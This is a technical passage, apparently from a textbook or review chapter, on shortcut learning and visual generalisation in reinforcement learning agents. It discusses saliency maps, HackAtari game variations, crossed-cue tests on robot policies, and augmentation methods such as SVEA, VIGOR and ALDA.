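Researchers often start with saliency maps, like the ones that pointed to the timer in *Sonic*. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe the main ways to make them. A Jacobian map uses the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel, so it shows how much a tiny change in that pixel would matter. A perturbation map blurs one small region at a time and records how far the outputs move. An object map covers a whole object with the background colour and does the same. If $\ell(o)$ stands for the outputs on image $o$, and $o_k$ is the image with region $k$ blurred or covered, the last two methods amount to

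$$S_k=\lVert \ell(o)-\ell(o_k)\rVert .$$

The single number for each region measures the size of its influence, but not what information the network takes from it. Blurring also produces images that would never appear in the game, so a large response may partly reflect how the network handles strange input.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

These maps can be misleading, as in the Atari game *Pong*, where each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on the game and found that the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch.

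They also trained agents on a list of objects and positions instead of pixels, and converted the policies into readable decision trees. In the tree for *Pong*, the agent's move depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 99%. The ball also flickers, so the paddle's position is a steadier signal.

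Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. This changed only the game's appearance, yet both types of agent fell to about the level of random play. Object-based agents trained without any information about the opponent could play both versions, so the task was still solvable.

Hiding the opponent also gives agents that see pixels an unfamiliar image. Another variation avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it after it returns the ball. Its paddle is then at the wrong height for the agent to copy when the agent has to move. Blüml and colleagues found that a standard Q-learning agent, DQN, fell from 19 points to −15 in this version, and a PPO agent fell from 18 to −15. Random play scores about −21. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, so training on *Pong* doesn't always teach an agent to rely on the opponent's paddle.

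An invented policy shows why the maps look so reassuring. Suppose the agent moves its paddle to the height

$$0.8\,e+0.2\,b,$$

where $e$ is the height of the opponent's paddle and $b$ that of the ball. As long as the two agree, the agent plays perfectly. If the opponent freezes at 30 and the ball arrives at 80, the agent goes to 40 and misses. Covering the ball still changes the output, so a saliency map highlights it.

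*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents use the opponent's paddle this way, based on results from a custom version of *Pong*. One opponent tracked the ball only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. The baseline agent never scored above 15 points against this opponent in 10,000 training iterations. But changing how the opponent moves also changes the game, so this result alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

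### Testing what the maps suggest

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps. For all 46 claims, the papers treated the highlighted regions as the agent's focus, and for 40 they also explained what the agent had learned. Only three claims had further evidence, which for one of them was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

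Atrey and colleagues tested such explanations by changing the state of a running game and letting the game draw the new picture. In *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route, as an agent could use the timer in *Sonic*. To test this, they fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers.

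Edits to the score reduced rewards by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, so the saliency map correctly marked the score as important. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same course under every edit. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the map gave almost no indication of which edits would hurt the agent.

Atrey and colleagues also tested their impression that enemies in *Amidar* were more salient when they were close to the player. They found no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on the enemies' saliency.

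Their test in *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, is harder to interpret. The saliency maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel, its saliency changed, which they take as evidence against that explanation. However, the maps may have been accurate, and the agent may have learned to respond to a tunnel only in certain places. In that case, the mistake was to infer from the maps that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are.

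Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. They studied only one type of agent in two games, but the *Pong* results support the same conclusion.

Researchers have since tried to make saliency more objective by measuring it. In *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2024) present SimGRL, a method that addresses observational overfitting and what they call imbalanced saliency, in which an agent picks out salient features unevenly across the consecutive frames it receives. Their conference presentation, *SimGRL* (2024), introduces two task-identification (TID) metrics, the TID score and TID variance, to measure how well a network identifies task-relevant objects.

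A number is easier to compare than a coloured picture, which makes the comparison less subjective. But in *Pong*, an agent could get a high score for highlighting the ball and both paddles and still take the ball's height from the wrong object. Someone also has to decide beforehand which objects are relevant.

Some methods also use saliency during training. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the value function with altered images and their saliency maps, so that agents focus on task-relevant regions in both the original and altered images. Such training may help, but saliency maps that highlight those regions afterwards are weak evidence that it did, because the training aimed to produce such maps. Changing the relevant and irrelevant objects separately and measuring the agent's actions would give better evidence.

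### Simpler games and recoloured games

Blüml and colleagues applied this kind of intervention to many Atari games. Their software, HackAtari, edits the games' memory and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They tested four Q-learning agents (DQN, its descendants MDQN and i-DQN, and C51, which predicts a distribution of returns) and two policy-gradient agents (PPO and IMPALA). All had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames.

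The table separates a selection of colour edits from gameplay edits, which the overall average combines. It lists scores in the original game first, then in the variation.

| Game and edit | Type | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, player turns red | Colour | 99 to −1 | 94 to −3 | −3 to −1 |
| *Breakout*, ball and paddle turn red | Colour | 391 to 4 | 303 to 76 | 8 to 10 |
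| *Breakout*, all bricks turn red | Colour | 391 to 413 | 303 to 247 | Not tested |
| *Freeway*, all cars turn black | Colour | 31 to 25 | 33 to 28 | Not tested |
| *River Raid*, new colour scheme | Colour | 16,186 to 368 | 17,421 to 721 | Not tested |
| *Freeway*, all cars stop | Play | 31 to 8 | 33 to 35 | 18 to 36 |
| *Pong*, opponent freezes | Play | 18 to −15 | 9 to 6 | −15 to −12 |
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | Play | 13,525 to 0 | 6,244 to 0 | 460 to 2,431 |
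| *Seaquest*, no enemies | Play | 1,836 to 0 | 951 to 0 | 2,626 to 12,192 |

The colour edits give the clearest evidence of how appearance affects the agents. Turning the bricks red barely changed PPO's score, but turning the ball and paddle red removed nearly all of it. In *River Raid*, both agents scored below random play (about 1,476) with the new colours. The agents evidently depend on how certain objects look, but those objects matter to the task, so the results don't show that the agents relied on irrelevant scenery.

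They also leave open whether the new image was simply harder for the agents to see. The PPO agents see the game in greyscale, so a red ball differs from the original only in brightness. If the new shade is close to the background, the ball could be almost invisible to the agent while a person still sees it easily. Training new agents on the red version would settle this, as similar training did for the walking task in DMC Remastered.

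IMPALA lost more than half its lead over random play in ten of the 15 games. Seven of those ten had changes to gameplay. Only *Boxing* and *Breakout* were recoloured, and *Amidar* gave the player a different character.

Several of these failures have little to do with vision. In *Kangaroo*, the player is meant to climb to the top and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys because this earns more points. The agents had learned what the reward encouraged, and their strategy earns nothing when the monkeys disappear. In *Seaquest*, the missing enemies were also a source of points.

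With the cars stopped in *Freeway*, the chicken only has to walk between them. Most of the agents hardly ever got across, but IMPALA did slightly better than before. The score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it relied on the usual timing of the traffic or because it had never had to find a way round a stationary car.

### What the human players show

Blüml and colleagues ran the human study to establish that the variations were no harder than the originals. Of the 160 people who took part, they kept 128, excluding those who hadn't finished, had stopped playing or had reported technical problems. (One passage in the paper gives 134, but the experimental set-up and the appendix both give 128.) Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15.

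People's scores rose clearly in many of the games where the variation changed the gameplay. In *Freeway*, their scores doubled from 18 to 36 when the cars were stopped, so that change doesn't make the game harder. But their scores fell from 997 to 674 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the variation uses a different maze, so the claim that all 15 variations are simplifications goes too far.

The comparison favours people in some ways. They always played the variation last, after more practice. A sample instruction page in the paper also includes a notice that all the cars have stopped, which the agents did not get.

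The colour results are also less certain than they look, because only eight or nine people played each game. In *Breakout*, their average score went from 8 to 10 points, with intervals of 3 to 14 and 4 to 19. There is no sign that red objects bothered them, but these results can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. In *Boxing*, people ended up near zero, about the same as the agents, because they had never been good at the game. The study compares how well each player's skill carries over, but skill levels were very different to begin with.

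### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Blüml and colleagues also tested six types of PPO agent that receive information about the game's objects, either as simplified pictures marking where the objects are or as lists of positions. Recolouring hardly affected most of them. When the player in *Boxing* turned red, none of the six lost more than 14 points, while the ordinary PPO agent lost 100.

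This result is less impressive than it sounds because OCAtari, the tool that supplies the objects, can read them directly from the game's memory. An agent that gets an object's correct position whatever its colour has no visual problem to solve. The result supports the view that the ordinary agents fail at recognising objects, but a robot would need a detector to find objects in camera images, and a new colour could make the detector fail instead.

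Agents given the position of every object still did worse after most changes to gameplay. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed from *Kangaroo*, for example, they too scored zero. SCoBots, the agents with readable decision trees, did best, and their scores fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But their original scores were lower in some games, such as *Boxing*, where they scored 51 and the ordinary PPO agent scored 99.

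### Crossing the cue and the task

A crossed-cue test is a more direct way to look for a shortcut. In training, task A always appears with cue A and task B with cue B. The test swaps the cues, so following the cue and doing the task lead to different actions. The maze tests with coloured gems and lines worked in a similar way, except that neither object was clearly the right one.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used this design for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Their policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward. If $T$ is the instructed task and $Z$ the visual cue, training contains only the pairs $(T_A,Z_A)$ and $(T_B,Z_B)$, and the test uses $(T_A,Z_B)$ and $(T_B,Z_A)$. They define the shortcut rate as

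$$\text{shortcut rate}=\frac{\text{crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the cue's task}}{\text{all crossed episodes}}.$$

An episode can't count as both a success and a shortcut. What remains after subtracting both is failure of some other kind.

In one simulated experiment, a robot arm had to pick up one of two bowls, and the camera angle differed between the two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues recorded a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl when it first closed. These are the averages over three seeds for the largest difference in camera angle:

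| Policy | Success, usual pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |

π0 and SmolVLA had similarly low success rates, but π0 nearly always went for the bowl that matched the camera angle, regardless of the instruction. SmolVLA never did, so its failures must have another immediate cause. Some are probably due to poor execution, since it failed 38% of the time even with the usual pairs.

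The 45% rate for SmolVLA-V1, which uses an older vision-language model, is harder to interpret because a policy that picked one of the two tasks at random would follow the cue about half the time. A rate near 100% is therefore clear evidence of a shortcut, but an intermediate rate needs to be compared with how often the policy attempted the instructed task.

A shortcut rate of zero doesn't prove that the cue is harmless either. In a second simulated experiment, a robot placed a cube to the left or right, and each side was paired with a background colour in training. SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of episodes with the training pairs and 5% with crossed pairs, again with a shortcut rate of zero. Gerigk and colleagues then trained SmolVLA with task scrubbing, which makes the visual features a less stable guide to the task, and success with crossed pairs rose to 86%. They chose the scrubbing strength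 partly by its effect on crossed success, but that choice can't explain so large a rise. The background had probably been disrupting the robot's movements without making it choose the wrong side.

A stronger cue can turn an occasional shortcut into a consistent one. On a real robot, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour of a cup in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a background towel also matched the task, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cues in every crossed trial. Each figure comes from one trained policy and 40 trials, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact rates.

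Gerigk and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside the network. For a crossed image and instruction $x$, they compared the network's final internal features $h(x)$ with the average features for the two training pairs. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average for the pair with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the average for the pair with the same cue. The action margin is

$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

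A positive margin means that the features are closer to those for the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. Calculating it requires only the first image of each episode, so researchers can estimate the risk without running the robot. Unlike a saliency map, the margin indicates which of the two actions the network is about to produce.

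Their results also support the critique of saliency maps. In one experiment, they penalised networks for attending to the image when choosing actions, but π0 still followed the visual cue in 68% of crossed episodes. Reducing attention to the image therefore didn't stop visual information from influencing its actions.

The rates from this study may not apply to agents trained by reward, but the design does. If the cue and the task always match in training, neither reward nor demonstrations can teach an agent which one to follow. Freezing the opponent in *Pong* is close to a crossed-cue test, because the opponent's paddle and the ball then call for different moves. Recording how often the agent's paddle lines up with the opponent's instead of the ball would give a shortcut rate for that game.

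### What each test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which regions affect the network's output | What information the network takes from them |
| Simpler or recoloured game, with human players | The agent's skill doesn't carry over to a version that people find no harder | Whether the cause is a shortcut, an unfamiliar image or a lack of experience |
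| Hiding one feature | Whether performance depends on that feature being visible | Whether its absence confuses the network in itself |
| Training a new agent without the feature | Whether the task is solvable without it | What the original agent used |
| Crossed cues | Whether the agent acts on the cue when it conflicts with the task | Weaker effects of the cue, and cues that nobody thought to test |

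Combining the tests gives much stronger evidence of a learned shortcut. The evidence for the *Pong* shortcut is good because the rule was visible in a readable policy, the agents played badly when the opponent was hidden, and agents that had never received the opponent's position could still win.

Some failures can't be diagnosed by recombining cues, because the feature that changed at test time was constant in training. The skeleton agents, for example, trained only against black backgrounds. Training new agents against purple backgrounds would at least show whether that version of the game is harder to play.

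## What more varied training and augmented images change

If an agent relies on scenery because it correlates with reward, weakening that correlation should make the agent rely on it less. Researchers can do this by training the agent on more varied levels, or by keeping the same levels and altering the images before the agent learns from them (data augmentation). Both methods often help, although some of the best-known successes are less direct tests of this explanation than they seem.

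### More levels in CoinRun and Procgen

In CoinRun, the character starts at the left of a generated level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply in which practically every episode was new. All the agents trained for 256 million steps. The coin is the only reward, so the score is simply the percentage of levels completed. These are averages over five runs:

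| Training levels | NatureCNN, training levels | NatureCNN, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 CoinRun levels, both IMPALA and the smaller NatureCNN failed on a third of new levels. With 4,000 training levels, IMPALA performed nearly as well on new levels as on those it had trained on, while NatureCNN still had a gap of 12 points. In the linear model of Song and colleagues, ten levels were enough to make the learned shortcut almost harmless, whereas IMPALA needed several hundred times as many on CoinRun.

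Much of that difference probably comes from layout. CoinRun levels differ in the number, length and height of their sections and in how often obstacles appear, so even an agent that ignored all scenery would face unfamiliar arrangements. RandomMazes, a second game in the same study, shows only walls, empty squares, the goal and the agent. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and only 68% of new ones, and they needed 64,000 mazes to narrow the gap to one percentage point. These agents also had to explore and remember, which made the task harder, but they overfitted badly even without decorative scenery to rely on.

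Procgen has the same limitation. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that its level generator also picks the artwork and backgrounds, from a larger pool in some games than in others. The Procgen paper by Cobbe and colleagues, which found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels, also found that past a certain point, adding levels raised the score on the training levels too, which is rare in ordinary image classification. The researchers think that easier levels teach skills the agent needs for harder ones. More levels can therefore improve an agent in ways unrelated to scenery, so a rising test curve is consistent with the scenery explanation but doesn't rule out others.

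One CoinRun result suggests that varied behaviour matters as well as varied levels. With 500 training levels, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved its test score more than dropout, a penalty on large weights, batch normalisation or altered images. A bonus for unpredictable actions worked about as well as random actions, and neither method changes how the game looks. This fits the account of Suau and colleagues, in which an agent that always plays the same way makes incidental features reliable cues. However, the agents trained with these two methods ran for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others.

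### The diversity hypothesis

Varied levels also seem to change what the network learns to detect. Interpretability researchers who studied CoinRun proposed that features people can understand tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction, such as whole objects. They called this the diversity hypothesis, and reasoned that a network trained on a few levels can memorise them without learning a general coin detector.

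To test this, they trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features in each agent on whether the feature kept picking out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable after training on 100 levels, 14% after 1,000, 68% after 10,000 and 84% after 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new levels the agents completed rose from 63% to 99%.

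The agents trained on 100 levels provide the most direct evidence about the role of scenery. One agent's value estimate climbed smoothly, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. But the judgements were subjective, the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. The objections to saliency maps also apply to the maps behind these judgements.

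The researchers had better evidence for an agent trained on freshly generated levels, because they edited its weights to remove a feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. Buzzsaws then ended 12.8% of its attempts, up from 0.4%, while other failures hardly changed. This confirms that a feature in a well-trained agent did what it appeared to do, but not that the poorly trained agents used the background.

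Even the well-trained agent seemed to recognise objects in its early layers by memorised colour patterns. CoinRun has many different layouts but builds them from a small set of images, so the agent could succeed without learning more general features. Training on thousands of layouts may therefore do little to help an agent handle a new colour scheme.

### Varying only the background

KAGE-Bench, the platform game with separate controls for each part of the picture, is closer to a clean test because its background pairs keep the task the same and change only the background. When Cherepanov and colleagues gave agents several backgrounds, each episode used one chosen at random.

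| Training background | Test background | Success, training to test | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Noise | 90% to 1% | 98.9% |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 90% to 1% | 98.9% |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 80% to 65% | 18.8% |
| Black | Any of 128 pictures | 90% to 6% | 93.3% |
| One picture | Another picture | 94% to 85% | 9.6% |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 77% to 78% | None measurable |

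The second and third rows use the same test colours and differ only in training. Training on three plain colours instead of one cut the performance loss from nearly everything to less than a fifth. The test colours may not be entirely new to the agents, since purple and indigo are roughly mixtures of the red and blue they had seen.

This is strong evidence that variety helps, but it barely tests whether agents learn shortcuts, because a background that is always black can't predict reward. A direct test of the shortcut explanation would make the background colour predict the next obstacle during training and then break that link in a growing share of episodes. None of the benchmark's pairs does this.

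An agent trained against a single background picture handles new backgrounds much better than one trained against black, because black lets the agent treat every bright pixel as ground or as its own character. This rule always works in training but fails over most of the screen when the background is purple. A picture contains many colours and edges, so the agent has to learn what the ground itself looks like. By default, the picture also scrolls at half the speed of the camera, so similar steps appear in front of different parts of it.

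There are other possible reasons. Black pixels have the value zero, so a black background doesn't train the first layer's weights to handle other backgrounds. The pictures may also resemble one another, which would make a new picture an easy test. Training agents on a single plain colour other than black would help to separate these explanations, but the benchmark's pairs don't include this. They also don't test agents trained on pictures against purple or noise, so the protection may extend only to other pictures.

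### Four ways to alter a training image

Augmentation creates variety without a new simulator. The agent plays in one unchanging scene and stores what it sees. Before each update, a program alters the stored images but leaves the actions and rewards as they were. Four alterations are common:

- A random shift moves the whole picture by a few pixels.
- Recolouring changes the colours of the image or of parts of it. In one version, cutout-colour, the program covers random rectangles with random colours.
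- Random convolution passes the image through a small filter with freshly drawn weights. This changes colours and textures but keeps most outlines.
- Random overlay blends in an unrelated photograph. If the blend is half and half, a pixel with red, green and blue values of (0, 200, 200) and a photograph's pixel of (100, 50, 0) give (50, 125, 100).

The earlier example with two weights shows what such changes can do. The image was $(s,s)$, an object and a piece of scenery that both show the state, and the right action was $-s$. Suppose the program adds random noise with variance $\sigma_f^2$ to the object and $\sigma_g^2$ to the scenery. The average cost becomes

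$$\tfrac12(1+w_f+w_g)^2+\tfrac12\sigma_f^2w_f^2+\tfrac12\sigma_g^2w_g^2,$$

and at its lowest point

$$\frac{w_f}{w_g}=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

If the noise affects only the scenery, the object's weight goes to $-1$ and the scenery's to zero. If the scenery gets ten times as much noise variance as the object, the scenery still keeps one eleventh of the total weight. If both get the same amount, they share the weight equally, as they did without augmentation. To reduce reliance on the scenery, an augmentation therefore has to disturb it more than the features that matter. A linear policy exaggerates the problem, because a deep network can learn to recognise an object through considerable noise, but a deep network should also come to rely more on whatever the augmentation leaves undisturbed.

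Cutout-colour was among the first of these methods to help an agent generalise. In CoinRun, it raised scores on new levels when the agent trained on only 500 levels. Adding a weight penalty and batch normalisation raised scores only slightly further, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that these methods may all address similar causes of poor generalisation.

### Keeping a clean target in Q-learning

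Strong image alterations can also stop an agent from learning at all. The problem is most serious in Q-learning, where the target for the current image depends partly on the network's own estimate for the next one. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) traced the problem to two causes in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*.

The first problem is that the target changes at random. If a step earns 1 point, the discount factor is 0.99 and the network estimates the value of the next image as 50, the target is 50.5. If one overlay changes that estimate to 40 and another changes it to 60, the target is 40.6 or 60.4 depending on the overlay, although nothing in the game has changed. The network learns from these errors, then uses its altered estimates to compute further targets.

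The altered images can also dominate the updates. If the network can't fit them well, their large errors outweigh those of the ordinary images, and its estimates get worse for both kinds of image.

Their method, SVEA, computes the target $q$ from the unaltered next image and trains the network to reach it from both versions of the current one:

$$q=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(o',a'),$$

$$L=\tfrac12\big(Q(o,a)-q\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(Q(o_{\text{aug}},a)-q\big)^2.$$

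Here $o_{\text{aug}}$ is the altered image and $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The policy trains only on unaltered images. It benefits from the alterations indirectly, since it uses the encoder that the Q-value loss trains. ("Unaltered" is relative, because all the images get a small random shift.)

In SODA, an earlier method by Hansen and Wang, the agent learns its task from ordinary images, while a separate loss trains the encoder to give an altered image the same encoding as its original. SVEA drops this separate loss and trains the Q-values on both original and altered images.

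Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ, which also applies the alteration to the images used for the target. Across five tasks and six alterations, SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 combinations. The difference was largest when a simulated robot arm had to push a cube. Adding random convolution to DrQ cut its success in the training scene from 76% to 13%, while SVEA reached 72% with the same alteration. In scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, SVEA succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 26% for DrQ without the convolution.

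On an easier task, reaching for a mark, DrQ with random convolution succeeded in 59% of training episodes and 77% of test episodes. A negative generalisation gap like this isn't a sign of a good agent. The agent had trained only on altered images, so the ordinary scene may have been less familiar to it than the test scenes.

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, overfitted more than convolutional networks. With DrQ, a transformer scored 94 on the walking task with new colours, while a convolutional network scored more than 500. Training the transformer with SVEA and random convolution instead raised its score to 877.

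### Split batches for a world model

Agents that plan with a world model need stable predictions as well as stable values. VIGOR, the method of Park and colleagues, builds on the planning agent TD-MPC2 and tries to stabilise both. It randomly splits each batch of training images in half, gives every image a small random shift, and adds an overlay to the images in one half.

The agent encodes the mixed batch and uses its world model $d$ to predict the encodings of the next few steps. The dynamics consistency loss compares each prediction with the encoding of the image that really followed, after only a small shift:

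$$L_{\text{dyn}}=\big\lVert d(\hat z_{t+h-1},a_{t+h-1})-z^{\text{weak}}_{t+h}\big\rVert^2,\qquad h=1,\dots,H.$$

Here $\hat z$ is the model's running prediction, which starts from the mixed batch. A rollout that starts from an image overlaid with a photograph must therefore reach the same states that the lightly shifted images lead to.

The second loss works on the encoder, much as in SODA. It compares two encodings of the same frame, one with the overlay and one without, after scaling both to length 1:

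$$L_{\text{enc}}=\left\lVert\frac{z^{\text{strong}}}{\lVert z^{\text{strong}}\rVert}-\frac{z^{\text{weak}}}{\lVert z^{\text{weak}}\rVert}\right\rVert^2.$$

In both losses the encoding of the lightly shifted image serves as a fixed target. Only the other side moves to meet it.

Across all the changed scenes, VIGOR raised TD-MPC2's average return from 599.1 to 777.6 on the six control tasks and from 40.2 to 131.8 on the four robot-arm tasks. Park and colleagues also added VIGOR, without retuning, to DreamerV3, which has a different kind of world model. Its average return rose from 635.3 to 767.8 on the control tasks and from 64.3 to 98.1 on the robot-arm tasks, so the gains don't depend on TD-MPC2's design.

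To find out which parts matter, they removed them one at a time on two control tasks and two robot-arm tasks:

| Version | Control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Small shifts only | 690.2 | 113.4 |
| Overlay on every image, no shift | 399.4 | 148.6 |
| Shift and overlay on every image | 516.0 | 188.6 |
| Without dynamics consistency | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Without encoder consistency | 770.2 | 211.0 |
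| Without either consistency loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |

On the control tasks, putting an overlay on every image was worse than using no overlays, as we would expect if the agent needs some nearly clean images to learn from. On the robot-arm tasks, where the test scenes differ more from training, overlays helped even when every image had one. When Park and colleagues moved away from an even split between lightly shifted and overlaid images, favouring shifted images did less harm on the control tasks, while favouring overlaid images did less harm on the robot-arm tasks.

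In the bottom row, the agent trained without the two losses did worse on both sets of tasks than one trained with only small shifts. That version seems to have kept its mixed batches. If so, the overlays did more harm than good without the losses, which train the agent on what should stay the same.

Removing dynamics consistency reduced performance on the robot-arm tasks far more than removing encoder consistency did. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that errors compound when the agent plans. But the dynamics loss trains the encoder as well as the world model, so a worse encoder could account for some of the drop.

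### Where augmentation fails

Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents with cutout-colour augmentation on eight of the hardest pairs in KAGE-Bench. All of these agents mastered the training version, whereas the average training success of agents trained without augmentation ranged from 60% to 95%. Augmentation therefore made learning more reliable. The next table compares success in the test version for five of the pairs.

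| Change in the test | Plain PPO | PPO with cutout-colour |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes identical to the character | 6% | 34% |
| Four glowing lights | 4% | 23% |
| Much brighter picture | 4% | 16% |
| Every hue reversed | 1% | 3% |
| Red ground instead of cyan | 32% | 4% |

Two of the other pairs replace a black background. Their average return rose from −1,979 to −304 with noise and from −1,489 to −261 with purple. Seven of the eight pairs improved, but the agents still failed most episodes in every test in the table.

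The red ground is the exception, and the two-weight example suggests a reason. In training, random colours appeared across the picture and never meant anything, while the real ground stayed cyan wherever a rectangle didn't cover it. An agent could learn to treat cyan as ground and patches of any other colour as clutter, so a red ground would look like clutter too. Nobody has tested this, but recolouring the ground itself during training would be a simple check. If the explanation is right, augmentation moved the agent's dependence from the background to the colour of the ground.

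Alterations that move the picture were much less successful. PPO agents trained on randomly cropped and resized images succeeded in only about 1% of training episodes, as did CURL, DrQ and SVEA agents. Cherepanov and colleagues believe that these alterations change where things appear on the screen, which the agent relies on to judge distances and time its jumps. Some crops also removed the character from view.

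The comparison between the two PPO versions supports them, because only the alteration differed. The results for the other three methods are weaker evidence. Those methods learn off-policy and ran through an adapter between two software systems, so something other than the alteration may have stopped them from learning. DrQ and SVEA learn well with small image shifts on the simulated robot tasks, so shifting the image isn't harmful on every task. An alteration is safe only if it leaves the right action unchanged, which depends on the task.

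Park and colleagues report a related weakness in VIGOR, which still has difficulty with unfamiliar camera rotations. They attribute this to its focus on changes of colour and texture. Rotating the camera leaves the physics and rewards unchanged but moves every object in the image, and training with small shifts or overlays doesn't prepare the encoder for that.

### Separating the factors instead

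Training on variations could take a lot of data and computation if an agent needed examples of every possible background, colour and light. In *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2024) argue for instead building a network that separates these factors by itself. Their method, ALDA, appeared at the ICML conference in 2025.

ALDA encodes each frame as twelve numbers and trains a decoder to redraw the frame from them, so the encoding has to keep the scenery as well as the robot. Ideally, each number describes one thing, such as the angle of the torso. This is called a disentangled representation. Each number also has its own short list of stored values, and the agent pulls the encoder's output $f_j$ towards the nearest one:

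$$z_j=\sum_k \frac{e^{-\beta|f_j-v_{jk}|}}{\sum_l e^{-\beta|f_j-v_{jl}|}}\,v_{jk}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, this amounts to picking the closest stored value. If the stored values are 0, 0.5 and 1, and an unfamiliar image produces 1.7, the agent uses 1. Batra and Sukhatme compare this to memory, because the agent recalls the most similar thing it has seen. If the factors are separate, this replaces an unfamiliar colour with a familiar one and leaves the angle of the torso unchanged.

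On four control tasks, with five seeds each, ALDA did better in changed scenes than every other method in the comparison except SVEA, which trained on images overlaid with photographs from a large collection. ALDA, which trained only on the original scene, came close to SVEA and matched it in some cases. SVEA could fall behind when it trained with other alterations instead of the photographs. All the methods did badly on the Distracting Control Suite, where the camera shakes and a video plays in the background. Park and colleagues didn't include ALDA in their comparison, so its results can't be compared directly with VIGOR's.

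The scores are better established than the mechanism. When Batra and Sukhatme changed one of the twelve numbers at a time and decoded the result, most numbers controlled one aspect of the robot. But the evidence that ALDA stores colour separately comes from an agent trained on many colours. The agents in the main test had seen only one colour scheme, so they had no examples of colour changing on its own. An unfamiliar colour might disturb all twelve numbers, and ALDA would then map each one to a familiar value that could be wrong. This may still help by limiting the damage, even if the factors aren't cleanly separated.

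Batra and Sukhatme also offer a proof that augmentation is a weak form of disentanglement. They argue that if Q-values don't change with the scenery, no number in the encoding can mix scenery with relevant facts. This holds only if the Q-function can't cancel the scenery out. Suppose one number is $s+e$ and another is $e$, where $s$ is relevant and $e$ is scenery. Their difference is $s$, so a Q-function that uses only the difference doesn't depend on $e$, even though the first number mixes the two.

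They may also be too pessimistic about what simple cases require, since in KAGE-Bench training on three pictures was enough for agents to handle a fourth. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) extends ALDA's approach to robots that learn by imitation and reports similar gains.

### Learning to ignore a change, or having seen it before

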